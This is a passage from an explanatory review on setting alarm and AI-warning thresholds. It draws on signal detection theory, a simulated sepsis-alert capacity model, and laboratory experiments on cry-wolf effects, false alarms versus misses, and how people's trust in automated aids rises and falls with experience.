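| 84% | 5% | 60% | 50% | 17,000 | 50,000 |
| 98% | 1.7% | 20% | 20% | 7,000 | 81,000 |

The losses are for 10,000 cases, again counting one false alarm as 1. With no warning system, the 100 events would cause a loss of about 100,000.

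At the assumed compliance, the bottom row is the worst of the three, although it would be by far the best if people acted on every warning. The machine detects 98 of the 100 events, but people respond to only about 20 of them. The 80 events that get no response account for about 80,000 of the total loss of 81,000, and about 1,100 false responses account for the rest. The strictest threshold has a lower total loss, even though the machine misses more than half of the events at that setting.

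The ranking depends on the compliance figures. The lowest threshold would again be the best of the three if people acted on more than about 53% of its warnings. We can't tell from theory whether they would, but the experiments in the next section measured how far compliance falls.

Theory can distinguish reasons why compliance with warnings might fall. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models judges who receive risk scores for defendants. In one version, a judge has a limited capacity to respond and follows the algorithm less as the share of "high risk" predictions rises, whether or not those predictions are correct. In another, the judge learns how each case turned out and follows the algorithm less as its errors accumulate. Lowering the threshold for a rare event reduces compliance in both versions. But a more accurate model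 that produced just as many warnings would restore compliance only if errors had caused the drop.

### When the argument fails

If compliance is complete, for instance because the system acts automatically or a protocol requires staff to respond, the best threshold for the machine alone is also best for the person and machine together. If staff thoroughly check every case regardless of the warnings, the threshold makes little difference. Most workplaces lie in between. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2008), in *The Complexity of Signal Detection*, looked at air traffic controllers who acted independently of an alert or waited for more information before responding to it. A simple count of alerts followed by action could record both as non-compliance, although neither necessarily leaves a danger unattended.

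The table also assumes that people ignore true and false warnings equally often. If they can tell some of them apart, the low threshold looks better. Suppose they still act on only 20% of its warnings, but those include 60% of the true ones. The cost falls from 81,000 to about 42,000, which is below the 50,000 for the middle threshold. (People would presumably choose well among the middle threshold's warnings too, so the comparison flatters the low one.)

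A low threshold can also free people's attention, a benefit the table leaves out. With few misses, they can safely rely on silence while they do other work. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, cite Sorkin and Woods for the conclusion that a person with a warning system may outperform an unaided person only when false alarms are relatively rare. Yet the student pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's own study did better with a system that made four false alarms for every miss than with one that made equal numbers of each.

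The person's evidence may also overlap with the machine's. Meyer and Kuchar assume that the two are independent given the true state of the case. A doctor who reads the same lab results as the model violates this assumption, and may treat the model's agreement as independent confirmation even though it rests largely on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves that, once the AI is good enough, people who neglect the overlap do worse with its help than the AI does alone. When the overlap is severe, this happens as soon as the AI is better than the unaided person. People who allowed for the overlap correctly would always improve on the AI's performance alone.

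The best threshold may also differ between operators. Gadala and colleagues describe two plausible theories about collision alerts for drivers. Novices overlook more dangers than experts, which suggests giving them a lower threshold. But novices may also brake suddenly at false alarms that an expert would ignore, which suggests giving them a higher one. Both effects are real, and a designer has to test the particular system to find out which is stronger.

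Designers who don't know what their operators know may still do well with the machine's own threshold. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) considers a designer who shows people only whether a score is above or below a threshold, and proves that the best threshold is approximately the one a rational person would use if they had only the score. In the paper's experiment, 150 loan specialists decided which applications to approve. Their decisions were more accurate with a threshold of 50% than with 30%, 70% or the raw score, and 6 percentage points more accurate than with no AI.

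This is a serious counterargument, but it covers a different situation. The loan specialists earned the same bonus for avoiding either error, whereas here one error is 999 times as bad as the other. The approximation also gets worse when a small change in the cut-off alters many people's decisions, as it does when compliance falls steeply.

### Counting the costs twice

The machine's threshold and the operator's criteria both include the cost ratio, so it is easy to count the costs twice. Lowering the machine's threshold because misses are so costly makes a warning weaker evidence, and the ideal operator avoids double counting by using the term F/H to discount the warning accordingly. In the three rows of the table above, a warning multiplies the odds of an event by 28, 5.3 and 1.75.

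Suppose a hospital moves from the strictest of those thresholds to the lowest without telling its nurses. A warning used to mean a 22% chance of an event and now means 1.7%. With a cost ratio of 999, a nurse should act on any probability above 0.1%, so she should stand down after a warning only if her own examination gives evidence stronger than about 18 to 1 against an event. If she still takes a warning to mean 22%, she will stand down only when that evidence is stronger than about 280 to 1. The hospital has already allowed for the harm of a miss by lowering the threshold, and she allows for it again by treating a warning as stronger evidence than it now is.

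Fear of blame can add to the problem. A doctor who overrules a warning and turns out to be wrong may face questions that a doctor who received no warning would not. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, represent this as an extra personal cost, Δ, for a miss that follows a warning. After a warning, the doctor then acts when the probability exceeds

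C_FA / (C_FA + C_M + Δ)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm and fear of blame doubles that ratio, the doctor acts when the risk is above 0.5% instead of 1%. The doctor then follows some warnings they should have overruled based on their own evidence, and the patient loses the benefit of a second opinion.

McLaughlin and Spiess show that, under certain regularity conditions, a system should warn less often as users have more to lose by overruling its warnings. So a designer may need a stricter threshold for warning whether people follow too few warnings, as in the table, or too many. They also suggest that the system give no recommendation in doubtful cases, so that the doctor can use their own judgement without overruling it.

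### When staff cannot respond to everyone

Even a nurse who believes every warning can check only a limited number of patients at once. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) models this limit together with imperfect compliance. In the model, an algorithm flags the people with the highest scores, and a flag makes someone more likely to request a service, though some people request it without one. If requests exceed places, the places go to requesters at random. The same model describes a hospital in which a warning makes a member of staff more likely to check on a patient.

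Their example has 100 people, each of whom requests the service with a probability of 10% if unflagged and 60% if flagged. The scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the algorithm ranks everyone correctly. If a score is the probability that someone really needs the service, the model gives these results:

| Share flagged | Expected requests | People in need served, 10 places | 20 places | 40 places |
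|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Top 20% | 20 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Top 30% | 25 | 7.1 | 14.2 | 17.8 |
| Top 40% | 30 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 21.0 |
| Top 60% | 40 | 6.5 | 13.0 | 26.0 |
| Everyone | 60 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

With 40 places, flagging the top 40% brings in only 30 requests and leaves 10 places empty. Flagging the top 60% fills all 40 places and raises the number of people in need who get the service from 21 to 26.

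With 10 places, enough requests arrive without any flags to fill them all. A manager who only matched requests to places would therefore flag nobody and serve 5 people in need. Flagging the top 30% raises this to 7.1, because requests from people at high risk displace some of the unprompted ones. Flagging more people than that brings in requests from people at lower risk, who take places from those at higher risk.

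Chan and colleagues prove that the best threshold is always the lower of two: the one at which the expected requests just fill the places, and the one that gives the highest average need among the people served. In this example, the second threshold flags the top 29%. It is the lower of the two with 10 or 20 places, but with 40 places the first is lower. At 20 places the choice hardly matters, since flagging the top 20% serves 14.0 people in need and flagging the top 30% serves 14.2.

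Chan and colleagues find that a threshold based only on a fixed cost ratio is generally not the best, because it doesn't change with staffing. This is compatible with the expected-cost rule if the rule counts all the costs. When every place is taken, the cost of a false alarm includes the harm to the displaced patient as well as the wasted time. The cost ratio therefore falls as a ward gets busier.

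They then simulated a sepsis alert using records of 85,160 hospital stays at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. Each simulated shift had 200 patients and one physician assistant, a clinician who could check on between 10 and 100 of them in eight hours. As long as there was time, the assistant checked on a flagged patient with a probability of 60% and on any other patient with a probability of 10%. They measured success by the number of patients developing sepsis whom the assistant reached during the shift.

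Two ordinary fixed thresholds, which flagged the top 20% and the top 40% of patients, lost up to 40% of the best threshold's benefit. A hospital would need about 67% more staff capacity to make up a loss of that size. When time was shortest, the best threshold for the Epic model flagged only the top 8% of patients.

The capacity also affected which model was better. The Epic model had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.826, and a model trained by Chan and colleagues had 0.806. Yet when the assistant could check on only 10 to 30 patients, the model with the lower AUC reached 13.1% more sepsis cases on average and up to 22.8% more. The AUC averages performance over all thresholds, including many that this hospital would never use, and that model caught more cases at the strict thresholds that suit a busy shift. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) reports a related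 result for AI advice in general. Combining individually less accurate models raised the accuracy of human-AI teams by up to 9% over a standard model.

The sepsis figures come from a simulation, and no patient's treatment changed. Chan and colleagues chose the probabilities of 60% and 10% after consulting a clinician at the hospital, and did not measure them. When they dropped the assumption that places go at random and let the assistant see to the highest scores first, their rule stayed close to the best threshold except when capacity was very low, while the fixed thresholds lost up to 50%.

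A more serious limitation is the assumption that a flag stays equally effective however many people receive one. When there is room to serve every request, the best policy in the model is to flag everybody. On a real ward, a warning on every patient would give staff no way to tell patients apart, and they would soon stop responding to it. The model is therefore most useful for adjusting a threshold within a range where a hospital has already measured compliance. Outside that range, lowering the threshold to fill spare capacity could reduce the number of patients who get help.

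### Using two stages

Tiered screening splits the decision to warn into two stages. The first uses a low threshold to catch nearly all the events, along with many harmless cases, and the second uses a more specific check to decide which of them should trigger a warning. The cargo scanner described earlier works this way. A false alarm at the first stage leads only to a second check, so the cost ratio for that stage is higher, and its best threshold lower, than with a single stage.

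The second system also benefits because the first has already removed most of the harmless cases. Cazares explains that this helps the second system achieve a higher PPV even if it discriminates no better than the first. In the cargo example, 1% of all items contain explosives, but 15% of the items that reach the second scanner do.

For the system with a d′ of 2, the lowest threshold sends 98 events and about 5,560 non-events to the second check from every 10,000 cases. Suppose that check uses independent evidence, confirms 95% of the events and wrongly confirms 5% of the non-events. Staff then receive about 372 warnings with a PPV of 25%. If they act on 90% of them, they respond to 84 of the 100 events, and the errors add up to a loss of about 16,000, compared with 50,000 for the best single threshold in the earlier table. Even if each second check added as much loss as a false alarm, the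 total would be about 22,000. Starting from the middle threshold would save about 4,000 checks but raise the total to about 30,000, because 16 events would not reach the second check.

These gains depend on who carries out the second check. If it runs automatically, staff never see the first stage's false alarms. But if a nurse has to order a blood test after each first-stage alert, the nurse gets about 5,660 prompts with a PPV of 1.7%, and the original problem returns. If nurses ordered the test for only 20% of the prompts, staff would respond to about 17 events in 100.

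As with the cargo scanner, the second check must provide new evidence. In this example, it must also be able to handle more than half of all cases, or the crowding-out that Chan and colleagues describe will move to the second check. The check also takes time. A laboratory may have an hour to confirm a suspected infection, but a driver with less than two seconds' notice of a hidden vehicle has to act on the first warning.

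## Experiments on how people respond to false alarms and misses

Whether a low threshold helps depends on how many weak warnings people act on. In the previous section's example, the lowest of the three thresholds was best only if staff acted on more than about 53% of its warnings. In decades of laboratory experiments on unreliable alarms, participants responded to anywhere from one weak alarm in six to nearly all of them, depending mostly on whether they could check an alarm first and how much other work they had.

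### Ignoring alarms that are usually false

The standard reference for the cry-wolf effect is *Cry Wolf*, a 1984 book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. Two experiments published in 1995 measured how people's responses depend on the PPV. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) describes one in which alarms interrupted 138 undergraduates during a demanding task, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the PPV, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% answered either all of the alarms or none.

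*System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) measured how quickly people responded to warnings. Participants earned bonuses for accuracy in a tracking task and for responding quickly to warnings. Most responses were quick when the positive predictive value (PPV) of the warnings was 39% or higher, but most were slow at 25%, the lowest value tested. Getty and colleagues concluded that these strategies were essentially optimal for the bonuses and penalties on offer. Participants could earn more by continuing the tracking task before responding to a warning that was probably false.

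Matching is harder to defend. Suppose that 25 of every 100 alarms are true and nothing distinguishes them from the others. Someone who answers 25 alarms at random will miss about 19 of the 25 events and respond needlessly about 19 times, for about 38 errors in all. Ignoring every alarm would cause only 25 errors. If a miss is ten times as bad as a needless response, matching does as much harm as about 206 needless responses, compared with 75 for answering every alarm. Either answering all the alarms or answering none is always at least as good as matching, and the threshold rule can be applied to the PPV to determine which of the two is better.

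Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 people who played the operator of a chemical plant. Containers of product passed a control station, where an alarm system with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.09 flagged possible faults. The operators had to decide whether to send each container back for rework while also ordering chemicals, which required mental arithmetic. They gained 2 points for each correct decision about a container and lost 2 for each wrong one. Manzey and colleagues varied how many containers were faulty, so the same alarm system had a positive predictive value (PPV) of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the group.

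In the first experiment, the 56 operators had no way to check an alarm. In the second half, operators whose alarms had a PPV of 10% acted on 16% of them, while those whose alarms had a PPV of 70% or 90% acted on almost all of them. Of the 35 people whose alarms had a PPV of 50% or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and 3 answered nearly all. Since both errors carried the same penalty, ignoring every alarm was the best policy at a PPV of 10% or 30%. At 50%, ignoring every alarm gave the same expected score for the containers as answering every alarm, but left more time for the orders.

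So ignoring weak alarms can be rational or a mistake, depending on how much worse a miss is than a needless response. With a PPV of 10%, it is rational as long as a miss is less than nine times as bad. If a miss is 999 times as bad, the ratio used earlier, ignoring the alarm would be a serious mistake. The participants were also trying to maximize their own earnings. On a ward, a false alarm mostly burdens the nurse and a miss mostly harms the patient, so a response that makes sense for a busy nurse may be wrong for the hospital.

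Manzey and colleagues recommend taking the decision away from the operator in some of these cases. If nobody can check an alarm and a miss is much worse than a false alarm, they would require operators to respond to every alarm, whatever its PPV. Airlines already do this with the cockpit system that warns of a collision with another aircraft. If the PPV is above 50%, Manzey and colleagues would automate the response, since people then answer nearly every alarm anyway.

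### When people can check first

Most real operators can check the patient, gauge or radar screen before they act. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 new participants check any container. A check took about eight seconds, during which the participant could not work on the orders, but it always gave the correct answer.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even at a PPV of 10%, when only one alarm in ten was correct, people checked most alarms, and nobody ignored more than nine in ten. They made the right decision after 98% of alarms when the PPV was 10%, but after only 82% when it was 70%, because at the higher PPV they often acted without checking. The extra checking at the lower PPV took more time.

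By the experiment's own scoring, they probably checked too much. At a PPV of 10%, checking every alarm could earn at most about 16 points more per 100 containers than ignoring them all. Participants with a PPV of 50% or less completed about 14 fewer orders per block than the equivalent groups in the first experiment, which cost them 21 points. (That is an average over three groups, and checking was worth more in the other two.)

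People in this experiment also did not weigh the two errors equally. With a PPV of 90%, many accepted a 10% chance of a needless response and acted at once. With a PPV of 10%, they would not accept a 10% chance of a miss, even though the penalty was the same. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov et al., 2026) notes that designers currently have no guidance on how users weigh the two errors beyond assuming that they weigh them equally.

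Making the check harder, so that it took 14 seconds instead of eight, led participants to check slightly less often but did not change the pattern across PPVs. Adding a third task had a bigger effect. Participants whose alarms had a PPV of 10% then ignored most of them, and 3 of the 12 ignored more than nine in ten. This suggests that a threshold that works on a quiet hospital ward may fail on a busy one, even if the PPV and the effort of checking are the same.

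At the other extreme, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton (2014), in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, found no cry-wolf effect. Sixty students each used one of four aids that were equally good at telling events from non-events but had different thresholds, with hit rates from 67% to 91% and false-alarm rates from 3% to 15%. The students responded to about 97% of alarms whichever aid they had. Most of the alarms were true, and checking took little more than a click to switch windows. Zuniga and colleagues suspect that the false alarms did so little damage mainly because checking was so easy.

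### False alarms against misses

A designer choosing a threshold also needs to know whether frequent false alarms harm an aid's users more or less than frequent misses. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared the two directly. In the experiment, 32 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge on the same screen, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. Reading the gauge took some mental arithmetic. Each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge left its safe range in half of them.

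One group of eight had no aid. The other groups heard a spoken alert when an automated aid detected a failure. One aid was perfect, one detected all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms, and one raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were therefore right in 60% of trials. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect, and after every trial the screen flashed green or red to show whether they had answered correctly.

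| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with 32 false alarms | Aid with 32 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms heard | 0 | 40 | 72 | 8 |
| d′ of student and aid together | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average response time | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time after a true alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Failures missed by student and aid together | – | 4% | 7% | 4% |
| False responses by student and aid together | – | 7% | 30% | 18% |

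(The last two rows follow from the published rates at which students agreed with each aid.)

Students with the false-alarm aid did clearly worse than students with no aid. For someone who leans towards neither answer, a d′ of 3.03 corresponds to getting about 94% of trials right, and a d′ of 2.04 to about 85%. The miss-prone aid also seemed to do some harm, but the difference from having no aid was small enough to be due to chance.

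The false alarms lowered compliance, mostly by making students slower. Students whose aid gave false alarms still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, but took about four times as long as students with the perfect aid, presumably because they read the gauge first. Even so, they accepted 35% of the false alarms. Misses did not lower compliance. Students whose aid missed most failures responded to its few alarms as quickly as students with the perfect aid.

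More surprisingly, false alarms also lowered reliance. The false-alarm aid never missed a failure, so while it was silent its users could have ignored the gauge and concentrated on tracking. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking only in the first seconds of each trial, before any alarm or failure. The average tracking error was 243 with the false-alarm aid and 182 with the miss-prone one, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the other two groups. Error with the false-alarm aid was statistically significantly higher than with the perfect aid, but not than with the miss-prone one. Students with the false-alarm aid seem to have kept looking at the gauge when they didn't need to.

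The most relevant results for a designer are the error rates of user and aid together. Users of the false-alarm aid missed 7% of the failures, although the aid detected all of them. The other aid missed 80% of the failures, but its users missed only 4% because they watched the gauge themselves. The difference is about one failure per student, so it is weak evidence that false alarms cause *more* misses. But lowering the threshold to eliminate the aid's misses would not have reduced the users' misses here, and it would have caused many more false responses.

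Dixon and colleagues acknowledge an important confound in the experiment. The false-alarm group heard 72 alarms and the miss group only 8, and any alarm, true or false, interrupts other work. The number of alarms could also explain the apparent loss of reliance. In the false-alarm group, an alarm came in nine trials out of ten, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, so a student who looked at the gauge early may have been preparing to check the next alarm. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because these students then responded more slowly.

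An earlier experiment, in which people heard far fewer alarms, suggests that the number of alarms is not the only thing that affects how people respond. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots as they flew a simulated drone and watched for failures in its systems. One aid made three false alarms and one miss, and another made three misses and one false alarm. Busy pilots took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert from the false-alarm-prone aid and 4 seconds after one from the miss-prone aid. They detected 42% of failures with the false-alarm-prone aid, 58% with the miss-prone aid and 92% with no aid. When they were not busy, every group detected every failure. Each pilot faced only ten failures, so these percentages are rough. The pilots had also been told which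 kind of error to expect, so the delay may reflect that warning as much as the three false alarms.

These results do not mean that designers should generally prefer misses to false alarms. In the study of student pilots, Wickens and Colcombe concluded that misses are harmful enough to justify a higher false-alarm rate. Dixon and colleagues compared an aid that never missed with one that never gave a false alarm, and few real systems are close to either.

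### Whether false alarms make people distrust silence

In theory, reliance should depend only on the NPV, so a nurse who has heard many false alarms has no reason to worry more when the system is silent. The gauge experiment's results suggest that people do worry more, but the number of alarms makes those results hard to interpret. Wiczorek and colleagues designed a clearer test in 2012.

Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, a task meant to resemble screening luggage. Two seconds before each image, a red or green cue indicated whether to expect a threat. Half of the images contained one, and the students learned after each answer whether they were right. In two groups, the PPV was 90% and the NPV either 75% or 95%. In the other two, the NPV was 90% and the PPV either 75% or 95%. Because a cue appeared on every trial, true and false cues were equally noticeable. To measure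 compliance and reliance, Wiczorek and colleagues compared each student's readiness to answer "threat" after a red or green cue with their readiness without cues.

Compliance was about the same whether the NPV was 75% or 95%, but reliance depended on the PPV. When the PPV was 95%, a green cue made students more willing to answer "no threat", as it should. When the PPV was 75%, a green cue had no detectable effect on this, although it was right 90% of the time in both groups. With only 15 students in each group, the experiment could have failed to detect a modest effect of NPV on compliance, but the effect of PPV on reliance was large. All four groups did worse than they would have by simply following the cues.

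Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry arises because people fear misses more than false alarms, so any sign that a system is unreliable makes them reluctant to trust it when it gives no alarm. They cite a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which just a few misses sharply reduced reliance, while reducing compliance took a larger drop in PPV. Another explanation, that people notice false alarms more than misses, does not fit well here because the feedback made both errors equally obvious.

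The chemical-plant experiments show a similar sensitivity to misses. When checking was possible and the NPV was 98%, participants checked practically none of the containers that the system had passed. At an NPV of 93%, they checked about 40%, but only about 9% when they also had a third task to do, so people are quick to stop relying on the absence of an alarm only if they have time to check for themselves.

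But Manzey and colleagues found no sign in any of their four experiments that false alarms reduced reliance. The people with the worst alarms, 90% of which were false, checked almost none of the silent cases. The base rate may explain why the luggage task gave a different result. In the group with the worst alarms, only 5% of containers were faulty, so it was obviously safe to trust silence. In the luggage task, half of the images contained a threat and one green cue in ten was wrong. If this explanation is right, the loss of reliance that Wiczorek and colleagues found may be less of a problem for rare dangers such as sepsis, where silence is nearly always correct.

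People's responses to false alarms also depend on what they think is at stake. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, gave 72 students a similar search task and let them give up a few points to look at an image again. Half believed they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and half believed they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. The points were the same for both. Students using a system prone to false alarms rechecked more than anyone else under the cancer description, both after alarms and after silence, and less than anyone else under the tissue description. The groups were small, but the wording alone changed how much the same false alarms affected people.

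### False alarms that make sense

Signal detection theory counts every warning without an event as a false alarm, whatever set it off. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, argue that it matters to drivers whether they can see why a warning sounded. They call a collision warning an unnecessary alarm if the driver did not need it but can see the reason for it, as when a car drifts towards the driver's lane and then moves back. They reserve "false alarm" for a warning that sounds for no reason the driver can see, such as one caused by sensor noise.

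They tested the difference on 64 drivers, not all of them students, in a simulator. During a 27-minute drive, each driver met 5 situations that required braking or steering and 12 that looked risky but resolved themselves. One group had no warnings, and another had warnings only for the 5 real dangers. Drivers in the other two groups heard 17 warnings, including the same 5 true ones, so both systems had a PPV of 29%. The 12 extra warnings came during the situations that resolved themselves for one group, and 100 metres before or after those situations for the other, so that they seemed random.

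The drivers braked after 82% of the unnecessary alarms but only 35% of the random ones. Part of that gap is expected, since only the unnecessary alarms came when there was something to brake for. Four of the real dangers allow a better comparison, because both groups heard the same true warning. Drivers who had heard unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group, including the group whose warnings had all been true. Drivers who had heard random alarms slowed down less and swerved more, much like drivers with no warning system. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.8 for the system with unnecessary alarms, 3.3 for the accurate one and 2.5 for the one with random alarms.

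Half of the drivers in each group were also picking phrases from a list on a touch-screen. These distracted drivers had a quicker first reaction with any of the three warning systems, including the one with random alarms, than with no warnings. In the fifth real danger, when a parked car suddenly pulled out, the type of system made no significant difference. Collisions were rare and spread fairly evenly across the groups, so the experiment shows changes in braking and trust but not in crashes.

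If the distinction holds outside the simulator, the PPV is not enough to predict how a lower threshold will affect compliance. Lowering the threshold of a sepsis model might add alerts for patients with a fever and a racing heart who turn out to have flu, and a nurse would understand why those false alarms occurred. If the model relies on a pattern in the records that nobody on the ward can see, the extra alerts may seem random and reduce compliance more, even if the same proportion are false. Showing the reason for an alert might therefore help preserve compliance, although Lees and Lee did not test explanations.

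Drivers in Lees and Lee's experiment heard about one warning per mile, compared with about one per 100 miles in a road test they cite. Lees and Lee warn that people may come to find even understandable alarms annoying over longer use, which a half-hour drive could not show.

### From the laboratory to real alarms

These experiments are good evidence about causes because the researchers assigned people to different alarm systems at random, so a difference between groups is unlikely to come from who used each system. The experiments are much weaker evidence about how often a nurse or an air traffic controller will respond to an alarm.

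The most obvious difference between these experiments and real warnings is the stakes. Missing the digit 3 harmed nobody, and in several of the experiments participants lost as many points for a miss as for a false response. With equal penalties, it was rational to ignore an alarm that couldn't be checked if its PPV was below 50%. That cut-off is far higher than it would be if a miss could kill and a false alarm only wasted time. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that their equal penalties may have led people to ignore more alarms than they would in a real plant. But they also note that their participants could answer an alarm with a click or two, whereas a real response often takes considerable work, so real operators may act on fewer of the alarms they believe.

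Feedback was also unrealistically good. Students in the gauge and luggage experiments learned at once whether each answer was right, and Manzey and colleagues told their participants the alarm system's exact error rates before the main trials. A doctor who dismisses an alert may not find out for days whether it was true, if at all. Real users may therefore have a poor idea of the PPV and could respond too much or too little. Most of the participants were students who met the system for the first time that day, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how professionals who have worked with an alarm for years would respond.

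Finally, events in these experiments were far too common, which raised the PPVs. The aid with 32 false alarms had a false-alarm rate of 80%, yet 56% of its alarms were true. Bliss and colleagues and Getty and colleagues tested no PPV below 25%, and the lowest that Manzey and colleagues tested was 10%. The example in the previous section assumed that staff would act on 20% of warnings when only 1.7% were true. None of these experiments tested a PPV that low, so the 20% is a guess, and a hospital considering such a threshold would need to measure how its own staff respond.

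## Experiments on how trust changes with experience

A nurse who starts work on a ward with a sepsis alert has little idea how good it is, and has to learn from what happens after it sounds or stays silent. In experiments, people learn quickly when a system errs often and they find out each time, but much less reliably when events are rare and misses stay hidden. A hospital that sets a sensible threshold therefore may not be able to rely on staff to discover how to respond to the alert.

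Researchers usually define trust as a person's belief that a system will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain. Trust is calibrated when it matches how good the system really is. Overreliance means accepting advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. (Both words cover responses to alarms as well as to silence, so they are broader than Meyer's "reliance".)

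These definitions judge a response by how the case turned out. In the earlier example with a cost ratio of 99, staff with no other evidence should act on every warning, even though only 5% of the warnings are true. The usual definition would count 95% of their responses as overreliance, so eliminating overreliance is the wrong goal when one error is much worse than the other.

People's stated trust can also differ from their behavior. In their review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that people may have to use a system they distrust, and that people who agree with the advice may have reached the same answer alone. Experimenters can check whether people would have reached the same answer alone by asking for an answer before showing the advice, as 20 of the 22 reviewed studies did. Only two of the studies recruited subject experts or experienced AI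 users.

### How quickly trust rises and falls

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured 75 adults' trust in an algorithm after each of 40 trials. Participants memorised pictures and then had to say which of two images they had seen before. In each trial, they chose an image, saw the algorithm's suggestion and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust from 0 to 100. The algorithm was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and participants knew only that it was imperfect.

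| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

When only the advice differed, a wrong suggestion lowered trust about three times as much as a right one raised it. Wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points if the participant gave up a correct answer because of it, but by only 3.7 if the participant ignored it. A nurse who catches a case that the system missed may therefore lose less trust in it than one whose patient deteriorates, although the system made the same mistake.

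By the end of the experiment, which took most people about nine minutes, average trust was 57, 74 and 82 in the three groups, so participants had learned which algorithms were better. Trust still varied widely between individuals, with a standard deviation of 26 points in the 70% group.

People who lose more trust after a failure than they gain after a success are not necessarily biased. Suppose someone keeps a running average of how often the advice is right, and the average is 75%. A success moves it a small fraction of the way to 100%, which is 25 points away, and a failure moves it the same fraction of the way to 0%, which is 75 points away. The failure therefore has three times the effect, which is roughly what Yang and colleagues observed. If alarms have a PPV of 5%, one true alarm should raise the average 19 times as much as one false alarm lowers it. Yang and colleagues did not test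 advice that was usually wrong, so we don't know whether people would adjust in that way.

Other experiments also found that trust falls faster than it rises. Yang and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment in which Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days. Trust in an automatic pump rose slowly while it worked and dropped sharply after each of two faults. Such drops can hurt performance. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), after people followed an AI when their own estimate was better, they trusted it less on the next task and made larger errors.

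Studies disagree more about how the timing of errors affects trust and how trust recovers. Wickens and Xu (2002) suggested that a system's first failure damages trust more than later ones. Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, found little evidence for this in earlier research. He had people drive a simulated farm vehicle with an imperfect collision warning whose errors came in the first half of the session, in the second half or throughout. The more recent the errors, the less people trusted the aid and the less reliable they thought it was. If the same holds on hospital wards, staff's trust in an alert depends heavily on how recently it was wrong.

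In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust in a robot rose from 65 to 77 when it completed a delivery and fell to 57 when it then failed. An apology with a sad face restored 44% of the lost trust. After a failure in another task, it restored 38%. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), people's trust ratings for a bathing robot dropped when it started making errors, then returned almost to the starting level while the errors continued. The researchers could not explain this, but suggest that people may have thought the errors were minor.

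### Why experience misleads when events are rare

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, even the least reliable algorithm was right 70% of the time. Suppose instead that nurses use an alert with a PPV of 5%. If the alarms are independent, about 36% of nurses (0.95^20) will see only false alarms in their first 20. Another 38% will see one true alarm, which matches the PPV. The remaining 26% will see two or more, and so will think the system is right at least twice as often as it is.

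Twenty false alarms in a row are weak evidence that an alert is useless. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, staff should ignore warnings with a PPV of 0.5% and act on warnings with a PPV of 5%. But a system with a PPV of 0.5% is only about 2.5 times as likely to produce such a run as one with a PPV of 5%. Even with a PPV of 5%, a nurse would need 59 alarms to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one true one. If she stops checking before then, she also stops collecting the evidence that could change her mind.

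Misses are even harder to learn about. The system in that example has a hit rate of 84% and a base rate of 1%, so about one in 525 of its silences is a miss. Even if every miss were discovered, about 39% of staff would see none in their first 500 silences. Many misses are never discovered, or are discovered only long afterwards. Anyone who checks an alarm soon finds out if it was false, but when a screener lets a dangerous bag through and nothing happens, nobody learns of the error. Staff will therefore tend to get the impression that the system raises too many alarms and hardly ever misses anything. If a hospital asks them where to set the threshold, they may recommend a stricter one than the true error rates justify.

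### Searching for something that is rarely there

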